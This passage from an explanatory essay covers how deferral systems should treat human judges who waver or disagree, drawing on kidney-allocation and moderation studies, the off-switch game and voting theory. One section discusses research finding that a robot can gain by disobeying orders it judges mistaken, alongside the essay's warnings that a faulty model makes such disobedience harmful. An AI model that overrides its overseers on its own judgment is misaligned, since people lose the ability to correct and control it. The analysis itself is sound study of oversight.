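Keswani and colleagues next tested how well programs could predict each person's choices. For each participant, they trained two kinds of neural network on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. One kind scored the two patients and compared the scores. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group unstable on both measures than in the group stable on both, and the other kind showed a similar gap. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 percentage points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

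Part of the 0.16 gap reflects the lower noise ceiling for people whose answers vary, so a better program could not close all of it. In a second test, the researchers trained the score-comparing network on a single session and tested it on later ones. In the group unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would raise the error rate from the start but wouldn't make it keep rising. This rise is the study's best evidence that some people's preferences were changing, though growing fatigue could also produce it.

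Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why a person changed, even when collected over several sessions, and that future studies need to ask people for their reasons. They also note that their participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients, and that a study lasting days cannot detect changes that take years. Participants who finished all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, and a doctor's views on drinking and transplants might hold steady for that long but change considerably over ten years.

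### Disagreements that discussion can settle

Differences between people raise a similar problem, because a split vote may result from a misreading that a colleague could correct in one sentence. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 MTurk workers discuss cases on which they disagreed. One task was to decide whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, and official guidelines gave a correct answer for 25 of the 40 sentences.

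Workers first labelled the texts alone. The system then put them into groups of three with one dissenter, and they discussed each disputed text in two rounds of written chat. Afterwards each worker privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Some workers dropped out, leaving 308 groups for analysis, a third of which had only two members.

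The workers also chose from a list of possible reasons for the disagreement. Before the discussion, 49% of workers in the task about people and places expected missing context to cause disagreement, compared with 4% in the sarcasm task. More workers expected contradictory evidence to cause it in the sarcasm task (43%) than in the task about people and places (18%). After the discussion, 43% of workers in the sarcasm task blamed differing definitions of sarcasm.

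Groups were less likely to reach agreement if their members thought the answer depended on personal taste. The researchers estimated that the odds of agreement were about one ninth as high when everyone in a group gave this reason as when nobody did. The odds were about a quarter as high when the reason was unclear definitions or contradictory evidence. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to persuade each other may decide that the question was a matter of taste. This weakens the evidence that such reasons can predict which disagreements will last.

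Subjective questions were not clearly harder to resolve. Groups in the sarcasm task reached agreement somewhat more often, other things being equal, though the difference was not statistically significant. A designer who assumes that all disagreement about tone or offence reflects a conflict of values will probably miss some disputes that a short conversation could settle.

Discussion also made workers more accurate on the sentences that had a correct answer. The researchers had 24 other workers reconsider their labels without discussion, and 26 reconsider after seeing only how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably, so the benefit seems to come from hearing arguments, although both groups were small. This supports using discussion to correct mistakes, but it can't show that discussion improves answers when there is no correct one.

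Agreement can also come from pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers a bonus when the whole group chose the expert answer, which gave them a reason to converge. Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, perhaps because the others gave in. But on the sentences with a correct answer, groups that agreed were more likely to be right if one member had written much more, so that member may have had the better argument. About half of the groups that began two against one ended with everyone holding the majority's view. The researchers take this as a sign that their method discouraged conformity, but some dissenters who changed sides may have given in without being persuaded.

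### Ambiguous cases and divided judges

Designers can ask for answers in a form that separates uncertainty from disagreement, rather than wait for a discussion to show what kind of disagreement they have. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), Chen and Zhang asked each worker for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. A worker who is unsure how toxic a comment is will give a wide range, while two workers who are each sure but disagree will give narrow ranges that are far apart.

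The ambiguity score for a case is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score measures how much less of each range overlaps with each of the others than expected by chance. Suppose one moderator rates a comment between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another rates it between 0.7 and 0.9. Each range is 0.2 wide, so ambiguity is low. The ranges don't overlap, although an overlap of 0.2 would be expected by chance, so the disagreement score is 0.2. If the ranges were 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, ambiguity would be 0.6. Five sixths of each range would overlap, more than the 0.6 expected by chance, so the disagreement score would be about −0.23.

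Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on workers' ratings of the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments and the similarity of 50 pairs of words. To address ambiguity, they added context, either the message a comment replied to or a sentence using each word. To address disagreement, they had separate groups of workers discuss the cases and write guidelines, which they then gave to new raters. Under one toxicity guideline, statements about policies rather than people were not toxic.

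Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of comments and by 21.4% for the most ambiguous tenth of word pairs. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the most disputed tenth of comments and by 22.2% for the most disputed tenth of word pairs. Each tenth contains only five of 50 cases, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. But that effect should have lowered scores equally under both remedies, and only the matching remedy (context for ambiguity, guidelines for disagreement) produced a statistically significant reduction.

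A remedy for one problem sometimes worsened the other. Across all the comments, disagreement rose 3.5% with context, though the rise fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance. Guidelines significantly increased ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs, perhaps because they gave raters more to consider. Chen and Zhang also simulated a system that chose a remedy for each case based on the case's scores. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but neither drop was statistically significant.

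If context does increase disagreement about toxicity, it may be removing confusion that had hidden a conflict. Two people who can't tell what a comment means may both give it a middling rating, then disagree once they understand it. The guidelines, by contrast, can make ratings agree without changing the raters' values. A rater who follows the rule about policies may still think that a cruel remark about a policy is toxic.

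### Finding the cause in practice

To find out why judgments differ, a team building a deferral system can first ask the judges again, then give them any missing facts, then collect their reasons, and finally let them discuss the case. The order matters because each step is likely to influence the judges more than the one before. For example, once two moderators have argued about a post, the team can no longer find out how steady their separate opinions were.

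A judge who changes her answers on easy cases when she sees them again is probably making slips, so the team can average her answers or improve the form she fills in. If she changes her answers only on contested cases, she may find them evenly balanced, and more repetition will only measure her indecision more precisely. If two judges each repeat their own answers and still disagree with each other, slips are an unlikely explanation, though the judges may be relying on different facts.

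A changed answer that lasts through a third session is evidence of a changed mind, but most week-to-week changes don't last, and chance alone can produce one that does. Suppose a moderator votes to remove a post 80% of the time, independently in each session. She has a 16% chance of giving one answer in the first session and the other answer in both later ones. Memory can also hide a changed mind, because a judge may repeat an earlier answer she no longer believes.

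When people's preferences are unstable or their answers are noisy, a program that picks the questions predicted to be most informative can do no better than one that picks questions at random, and sometimes does worse. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found this in a simulation, reported in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*.

The next step is to give half the judges the same additional facts, such as the message to which a post replied, and show the other half the case again without them, since some answers would have changed anyway. If the answers of the judges who got the facts become steadier or closer to each other than those of the other half, missing information was probably the cause, and the system should supply those facts whenever it hands over such a case. If the judges who got the facts still disagree, they may have a conflict of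 values, or the team may have supplied the wrong facts. The choice of facts can also push judges towards one answer. A moderator who learns only that the author has broken the rules before may become stricter for reasons unrelated to the post.

Judges can often say what information they are missing. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some of the six said more information about the patients might change their answer.

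The team should then ask each judge to explain her answer and any change from an earlier one. A reason that misstates the case suggests a slip. If the judges assume different facts, they need more information. If they describe the same facts but give them different weight, they probably have a conflict of values. A judge who has changed her mind should be able to give a reason that also applies to other cases, and the team can check whether her answers to similar cases have changed to match.

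However, people's explanations may not match how they decide. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between ratings and choices was largest among those with stable answers, who relied on few features but claimed to use more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant. Explaining an answer can also change it. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their opinions during the conversation, so a judge's first explanation may be part of how she makes up her mind.

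The last step is for the judges to discuss their disagreement. They should record their answers privately before and after, with the option of saying that it can't be resolved. If a judge changes her answer because a colleague points out that she misread a sentence, the original disagreement was partly a mistake. If the judges understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the most likely explanation is a conflict of values, although a poor discussion can leave a misunderstanding in place. If they agree, the team should ask each of them again alone a week or two later, because a judge who merely gave way may return to her earlier answer.

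## Deferring to one person whose answers vary

Suppose a system hands posts to a single moderator, who votes to remove a certain post about six times in seven. The standard deferral rule compares her chance of matching the correct answer, y, with the machine's, so the team has to decide which answer counts as correct, even if it knows why she wavers. The team could use whatever she says when she receives the post, the answer she gives most often, or the answer she would settle on after thinking it over. These targets lead to different deferral rules, which can produce opposite decisions about the same post.

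### Her answer at handover

If the target is whatever the judge says when she receives the case, she is right by definition, and handing the case over costs only her time, c. If the machine keeps the case, it has to predict what she would have said. Let q be its probability for her likeliest answer. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − q, so the rule is

defer when 1 − q > c.

This is Chow's rule, except that the machine predicts the judge's next answer instead of a fact about the case. The rule has no term for her reliability. If there were no penalty for using her time, the machine would hand her every case where it was less than certain of her answer.

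This target makes sense when the decision belongs to the judge. If a patient has to choose between two treatments with different side effects, her answer today normally settles the matter, even if she leaned the other way last week. The target is also easy to use, because every past answer can serve as a label and nobody has to answer the same question twice.

The target is harder to defend for a moderator, because the system is optimized to predict her next answer, including the noise in it. Suppose her votes on a post split 55 to 45. Even a machine with a perfect model of her habits would mispredict 45% of her votes, so it hands her the post unless the penalty for using her time exceeds 0.45. If she votes the same way 99% of the time on another post, the same machine keeps that post whenever the penalty exceeds 0.01. The system therefore sends her the posts on which her votes are most evenly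 split, and acts on whichever vote she casts. If she clicks the wrong button, her mistake counts as the correct answer. A test against this target would report 100% accuracy on the cases she decides, however carelessly she decides them.

### The answer she gives most often

Using her most frequent answer as the target prevents an occasional slip from counting as correct. Let s be her stability on the case, and let q now be the machine's chance of naming her most frequent answer. She gives that answer with probability s, so, leaving aside the cost of her time, the rule is

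defer when s > q.

Suppose that, on the post that splits her 55 to 45, the machine has seen enough of her votes to be 90% sure which way she usually leans. If the target is her usual answer, the machine keeps the post, because she would give that answer only 55% of the time. But the machine would predict her next vote correctly only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45). If her next vote were the target, the machine would hand over the post whenever the penalty for deferring was below 0.46.

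Most judges would presumably want a system to follow their usual answer rather than a slip, but the usual answer isn't always the better one. If a moderator decides most posts at the end of a long shift, her usual answer is the one she gives when tired. If she has changed her mind, her old view may appear more often in her record only because she held it for longer. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither. They think the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values.

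A team that accepts this target can improve on a single answer by asking more than once. On one contested pair of kidney patients, Boerstler and colleagues measured an average stability of 85.8%. If a judge with that stability answers three times independently, the majority matches her usual answer when all three answers do, or when exactly two do:

s³ + 3s²(1 − s) = 0.632 + 0.314 = 0.945.

Three answers therefore raise the figure to 94.5%, and five would raise it to 97.7%. A third answer matters only when the first two differ, so the team would need 2.24 answers per case on average. The gain of 8.7 percentage points justifies the extra 1.24 answers if the penalty for each answer is less than about 0.07 times the penalty for an error.

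The 94.5% is probably too high, because it assumes that everyone is equally stable. The 85.8% is an average over people, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points. If half the participants were 100% stable and the other half were 71.6% stable, the average and the spread would be almost the same as in the study, but three answers would give 100% for the first half and 80.4% for the second, or 90.2% overall.

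It also assumes that each answer is independent of the others, which is doubtful. A judge may remember her vote and repeat it, and something like tiredness may affect all her answers on one day. If a moderator always removes a post when she is rested and always keeps it when she is tired, and she is rested six days out of seven, her stability is about 86%. Asking her three times on the same day adds no information, because all three answers will agree. The differences between sessions in both kidney studies, though partly an effect of small samples, give some reason to suspect that answers from the same day are alike. A team can check whether two answers match more often within a day than across days. If they do, the repeats should be days apart, which is impractical for a post that needs a decision the same day.

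### Her view after reflection

The third possible target is the answer the judge would settle on if she considered the case properly. This idea comes from reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and, where they conflict, revises whichever she is less willing to keep, until they fit together. Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly or when upset or frightened. On this approach, a moderator's steady verdicts on easy posts could help settle the contested ones.

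The rule is still to defer when her answer at handover is more likely than the machine's to match her reflective view. But we can't calculate that likelihood for her answer from her stability alone. For a judge with 85.8% stability, the answer on a given day is right 85.8% of the time if she would settle on her usual answer, but only 14.2% of the time if she would settle on the other. A perfectly stable judge would be wrong every time if her reflective view differed from her usual answer.

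The main objection to this target is that it is paternalistic. It lets a system overrule a judge's stated answer on her behalf, on the grounds that she would agree on reflection. She would find this hard to refute, because it concerns what she would think under conditions that may never arise. The economist Kirby Nielsen describes a similar worry in a Caltech article. Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, and telling someone who picked apples that she really prefers oranges "sounds crazy".

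One response is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which should stand. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The participants first decided whether to let each of several rules choose for them. One rule, consistency, meant that anyone who chose lottery A over lottery B one time would always do so. About 85% accepted it, while only 5% accepted its opposite. The participants then made their own choices, and 46% of those who had accepted consistency violated it.

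The researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone, and any of these decisions could affect their pay. In the 52 conflicts over consistency, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 79% of cases, left the conflict alone in 13%, and changed something but were still inconsistent in the remaining 8%. They never only dropped the rule. Across all six rules that the researchers considered reasonable, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%.

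This is good evidence that people often regard their own inconsistency as a mistake, at least when it is easy to see. The evidence is weaker for complicated rules. In a follow-up with 500 people online, the researchers tested a rule about mixing a third lottery into both options. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, but they changed them to fit its opposite just as often, so some may have been confused or following whatever rule they were shown. Lotteries also differ from moral cases. Someone who reverses a choice between two gambles may have little at stake in either answer, while a moderator who votes both ways may have had a reason for each vote that she can no longer remember.

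A team could adapt the method by showing a moderator both of her votes on a post, without saying which was more frequent, and asking whether she stands by one, both or neither. If she chooses one, the team can use it as the target without claiming to understand her better than she does. She may choose one only to look consistent, so the team should ask her again later. If the machine predicts which vote she would keep and acts on that prediction without asking her, the method is again open to the charge of paternalism. A partial answer, adapted from the first stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, is to ask her in advance whether she wants the machine to do this.

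### The off-switch game

A machine that aims at the judge's reflective view must compare its own uncertainty with her chance of making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse this comparison in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

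If the human always allows actions with a positive value U and stops those with a negative one, deferring gives the robot the best possible result whatever U is. Deferring is strictly better than the alternatives whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Now suppose the judge is right with probability s, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring gains 1 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. On average it is worth

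0.6s − 0.4(1 − s) = s − 0.4.

Deferring is worth s − 0.4 and acting is worth 0.2, so deferring is better only if s, the judge's chance of being right, is greater than 0.6. This is the standard deferral rule again, since the machine's chance of being right if it acts is also 0.6. Deferring to a judge who is right 85.8% of the time is worth 0.458, more than twice the value of acting, but deferring to one who tosses a coin is worth only 0.1.

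The result changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.4, and deferring is worth 0.9s − 0.5(1 − s), or 1.4s − 0.5. Deferring is better if s exceeds about 0.64, even though acting is the right choice 90% of the time. A judge who is right less often than the machine can still be worth asking because she will stop many of the harmful actions, which the usual count of errors weighs no more heavily than other mistakes.

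In this game, s is the chance that the judge's decision serves her own values, which may be higher or lower than her stability.

The size of her mistakes matters as well as their number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. If she is right 85.8% of the time about an action worth 1, she is right about 54% of the time when it is worth 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time when it is worth 5. If the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

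σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions respond strongly to value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled it at random, as often as she does now. If her decisions don't respond to value, the first term is zero and deferring cannot help.

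This model is somewhat reassuring about unstable judges. In the kidney studies, people wavered most between patients they saw as about equally deserving. If the two patients really have almost equal claims by a judge's own values, she loses little by choosing the wrong one, even though an error count would treat it as a full mistake. But a choice can also be hard because each option sacrifices something of great value, and then a mistake may be serious. A tired judge can also err as easily on important cases as on trivial ones.

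### When the machine misunderstands the judge

A machine that can tell when a judge is making a mistake should sometimes overrule her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to infer what its owner wants. If the robot has a correct model of her, always obeying is the best policy only when she never gives a bad order. Otherwise the best robot obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that serve her preferences. The more erratic her orders are, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly.

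However, the machine's model of the moderator may be wrong. She might remove a post because it contains a slur that the machine does not recognize. The machine would then be wrong to treat her vote as a slip and restore the post. Her votes may even look random to the machine because it can't detect what distinguishes the posts she removes from those she keeps. The kidney studies limited this problem by describing each patient with a fixed list of features, but a moderation team has no such list.

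In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot too obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what a judge cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

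They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and works out, for each one, which preferences would best explain that order alone. Those preferences should nearly always lead it to choose the action the human ordered. If they often don't, the robot's model probably lacks something the human cares about, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But the simulated humans had fixed preferences, and a real judge might change her mind. A robot that assumed her preferences were fixed could mistake her new view for a series of errors and keep acting on the old one.

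The machine also needs to measure its own uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's preferences from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked how far the estimate might be off sometimes deferred. This matters for a system that predicts a judge's reflective view, because it will have few examples of that view to learn from. If it treats its best guess as certain, it will have no reason to consult her about a post she has already judged inconsistently.

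### Judges with no settled answer

All three targets assume that the judge favours one option, but she may have no preference. If the form offers only "remove" and "keep", she has to pick one, and the system records a preference she doesn't hold.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 60 people in the first group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the second could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

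The more popular patients received 83% of the votes when participants had to choose. When participants could flip a coin instead, those patients received 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if the flips were left out. If the people who chose the coin had been indifferent, the 77% should have matched the 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many people who chose the coin must have had some leaning but thought it a poor basis for the decision.

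Very stable answers can therefore hide indecision. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. If a study repeated this question with only the two patients as options, the answers might be almost perfectly stable, even though most people didn't want such a small difference to decide who got the kidney.

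People may also be undecided for different reasons. In a second study, the researchers fitted several models to the answers of 106 participants who had used the coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best model was one in which people flip a coin when the patients seem too similar. For 22, it was one in which they flip when both patients seem highly deserving. A neural network, which doesn't explain the indecision, did best for another 30. With only 20 answers per person, the researchers can't say with confidence why any one participant was undecided, but indifference alone is unlikely to explain every case.

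What the system should do depends on why a judge doesn't choose. If she wants more information, the team should provide it. If she doesn't want to be responsible for the decision, somebody else should take the case. If she has considered both patients and thinks their claims are equal, then "either" may be her settled answer, and asking her again will only waste her time. Benavoli and colleagues model a human who cannot tell two options apart and so returns both, with a small penalty for not deciding. If a robot's information shows that the options are this close, it does better by choosing for itself.

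The answer form should let judges distinguish these reasons. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the option of a coin flip and, in another version of the experiment, replaced it with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". A form for human judges could offer a similar statement alongside "I need more information" and "someone else should decide".

When a judge says that either patient could receive the kidney, any choice by the machine matches her answer, but how it chooses still matters. If the machine settled every close pair by its best guess at which patient she leans toward, it would always give the kidney to the lighter drinker. Flipping a coin would give both patients an equal chance.

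## Deferring to a group that disagrees

Asking one moderator about the same post several times can show what she usually thinks, but it can't settle a disagreement between her and her colleagues. If each moderator judges consistently but they disagree with each other, the decision depends on who receives the post.

For example, participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues chose between two kidney patients. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. Participants chose patient A in 63.2% of their answers and patient B in 36.8%.

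These figures are percentages of answers rather than people. Average stability on this pair was 85.8%, and if everyone were equally stable, about 68% of people would usually choose patient A. For a system that asks each judge only once, the percentage of answers is more useful, so the calculations below use 63.2% as the population split.

A system that hands this pair to a group could aim to match the majority, match the next person it might ask, treat different groups of people fairly, or follow a procedure that people accept.

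### The majority's verdict

If the target is the answer that most people would give, the correct answer is patient A. One randomly chosen judge matches it 63.2% of the time. For a panel of three, the formula for one judge's three answers applies again, with p = 0.632 in place of the judge's stability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.252 + 0.441 = 0.693.

A panel of nine matches the majority 79.6% of the time and a panel of eleven 81.9%. A panel would need 37 judges to reach 95%.

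For this target, the machine only has to predict which side leads. If its confidence is 80%, it does slightly better than a panel of nine judges, so deferring to them would waste their time. A panel of eleven would do better than the machine by two percentage points, a small gain for eleven people's work.

The comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because a system can combine the panel's votes with the machine's prediction. Suppose the machine has the correct split, 63.2 to 36.8, but its prediction of which patient leads has only an 80% chance of being right. Each vote for a patient multiplies the odds that this patient leads by 0.632/0.368, or about 1.7. The machine's prediction starts with odds of 4 to 1, so a three-vote lead for the other patient is enough to overturn it. If the system keeps the machine's prediction unless at least six of the nine judges vote against it, it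 matches the majority about 86% of the time.

The panel arithmetic goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. He showed that if each member of a jury is independently right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. In his theorem, "right" refers to a fact, such as whether the defendant committed the crime, and the claim that each juror is right more than half the time is a substantial assumption. In the kidney case, "right" means agreeing with the majority of all answers, so the assumption is true by definition. A larger panel therefore more reliably identifies what the population thinks, but the population may still be wrong about who should get the kidney.

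People who believe that moral questions have true answers, and that most people's judgment about them is better than chance, can apply Condorcet's theorem in its original sense. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on research about voting to settle questions of fact, and argues that collecting opinions from diverse people reduces the chance of missing something important. This is a good reason to ask a panel which patient would live longer, but a weaker reason to ask it how many years of life should outweigh two more years of waiting.

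*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard methods for training language models treat the people who give feedback as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a single correct answer. This assumption fits the kidney answers badly, because most of the disagreement is between people with fairly steady opinions.

The panel figures also assume that the judges answer independently. Suppose that half the time, eight of the nine judges all copy the first vote. In those cases the panel is no better than one judge, and its overall rate of matching the majority falls from 79.6% to 71.4%. According to *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, earlier research shows that people tend to move towards what they think the majority believes. A system should therefore collect every judge's vote before it shows any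 judge the others' votes.

The judges must also be a random sample of the relevant population. If most of that population favours patient A, but all nine judges work at a hospital where only 40% of staff do, one judge matches the population's majority 40% of the time and the panel matches it only 27% of the time. Adding more judges from that hospital lowers the panel's rate further.

With three or more possible answers, there may be no clear majority to match. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, which could be three patients:

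| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A group's preferences can be circular even when each voter's preferences are consistent. A majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. The winner can then depend on the voting rule. In one such case, C wins if each option gets two points for every first-place vote and one for every second-place vote. A wins if the option with the fewest first-place votes is eliminated and its voters move to their next choice. B wins if the narrowest of the three majorities is ignored.

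A designer can make this choice without noticing. Halpern and colleagues point out that many pipelines reduce people's comparisons to majority labels before training, which amounts to ranking the options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In this example, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

### The next person's verdict

A platform that wants as few readers as possible to object to its decisions has a different target, the answer that the next randomly chosen person would give. Always choosing patient A matches that person 63.2% of the time, which is the noise ceiling for this case. A randomly chosen judge does worse. Judge and next person both choose patient A with probability 0.632², and both choose patient B with probability 0.368², so they match

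0.399 + 0.135 = 0.535,

or 53.5% of the time.

The same is true of any case and any number of answers. Let pᵢ be the share of the population that gives answer i. Two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability Σpᵢ². Since no share is greater than the largest share, max p, replacing one pᵢ in each product with max p cannot make the sum smaller:

Σpᵢ² = Σ(pᵢ × pᵢ) ≤ Σ(pᵢ × max p) = max p.

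The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The two sides are equal only if everyone agrees or all the answers that people give are equally popular. The argument also covers a panel that gives answer i with probability aᵢ. The panel matches the next person with probability Σaᵢpᵢ, which is again at most max p.

| Who decides | Matches the majority | Matches the next person |
|---|---|---|
| One random judge | 63.2% | 53.5% |
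| Panel of three | 69.3% | 55.1% |
| Panel of nine | 79.6% | 57.8% |
| Machine 80% sure which side leads | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Panel of eleven | 81.9% | 58.4% |
| Machine that knows which side leads | 100% | 63.2% |

In the standard deferral rule, the judge's chance of being correct is Σpᵢ² and the machine's is max p. The first is never larger than the second, so if the machine's estimate of the split is accurate, deferring to the judge can't improve accuracy, even if the judge's time is free. Deferring can help only if the estimate is wrong or the judge has information that the machine lacks.

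On the kidney pair, a random judge does better than the machine only when the machine has less than a 63.2% chance of picking the leading side.

A judge's extra information can matter much more. Suppose the machine has only the five listed features, while judges also read the patients' medical files. In two thirds of cases with these features, something in the files leads 90% of judges to choose patient A. In the remaining third, it leads 90% to choose patient B. Overall, about 63% of judgments favor patient A, so the machine can match the next judge only 63% of the time. A judge who reads the files matches the next judge 82% of the time, so the system should hand the case to a judge.

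*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice between these targets can affect a system's apparent quality. It cites a study of toxic comments that used a common score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the study took account of labels from people outside the majority.

One response is to train the machine on soft labels, so that it predicts the share of judges who choose each label. Gordon and colleagues object that these shares show how many people disagree, but a designer also needs to know who they are and why they disagree.

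### Fair treatment of groups

If a hospital always follows the majority on cases like the kidney pair, the minority who favour patient B never get their way. Somebody has to lose when there is only one kidney, but people who lose every time may reasonably feel that their opinions don't count. A randomly chosen judge would favour patient B 36.8% of the time, in proportion to the minority's size.

Real groups are rarely unanimous. Suppose 70% of a platform's users belong to one group, and 30% of that group want a certain post removed. The other 30% of users belong to a smaller group that the post insults, and 90% of them want it removed. Overall, 48% of users want it removed, so the majority rule keeps it. That decision satisfies 70% of the larger group but only 10% of the smaller one.

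A randomly chosen judge would remove the post with probability 0.48. On average, the decision would then satisfy

The weighted average is 50.8% of the larger group (0.48 × 0.3 + 0.52 × 0.7) and 48.4% of the smaller group (0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.1).

The smaller group's rate rises from 10% to 48.4%, while the rate for all users barely falls, from 52% to 50.1%. If the goal is to serve the worst-served group as well as possible, a random judge is much better than the majority rule.

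However, a coin toss would do even better, satisfying 50% of each group on average without anyone having to read the post. The random judge helps the smaller group by making the decision unpredictable, and a machine can do that without a human. This target also doesn't measure good judgment, so it may not capture everything people mean by fairness.

Averaging people's values can leave a minority with less than its proportional share of influence. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature of a dilemma, then averaged the weights into a single model.

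In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse how this averaging affects two groups when everyone within a group has the same weights. The minority wins a disputed case only when the averaged weights give its answer, and it wins a smaller share of disputes when the groups disagree more often. If 30% of people are in the minority, it wins about 26% of disputes when the groups disagree about half of all cases, but only about one in eight when they disagree about five cases in six.

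The result gets worse if people misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate its weights enough to cancel the minority's influence. In any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but then the majority wins every disputed case even when everybody is honest.

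A majority vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If the 36.8% who favour patient B care twice as much as the 63.2% who favour patient A, a designer who adds up strength of feeling would choose patient B, by 0.736 to 0.632. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison from each person isn't enough to tell an indifferent population from one split between two passionate camps. Two comparisons per person would be enough under certain conditions.

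The minority may well be more certain than the majority. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examined 135 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. As opinion approached an even split, the minority was sometimes the more certain side and sometimes the less certain one. Strength of feeling is a doubtful guide to who should get a kidney, because a judge can feel strongly and still be wrong. There is a better case for using it in content moderation, where the people who feel most strongly may be the ones the post insults.

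Some disagreements don't need a single answer. A platform can hide a post from readers who would want it removed and show it to the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate model to each group, and others that adapt one shared model to each user. They warn that adapting to each user may narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe. Giving different people different answers is also not always possible. For example, a kidney can go to only one patient.

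### Deciding by lot

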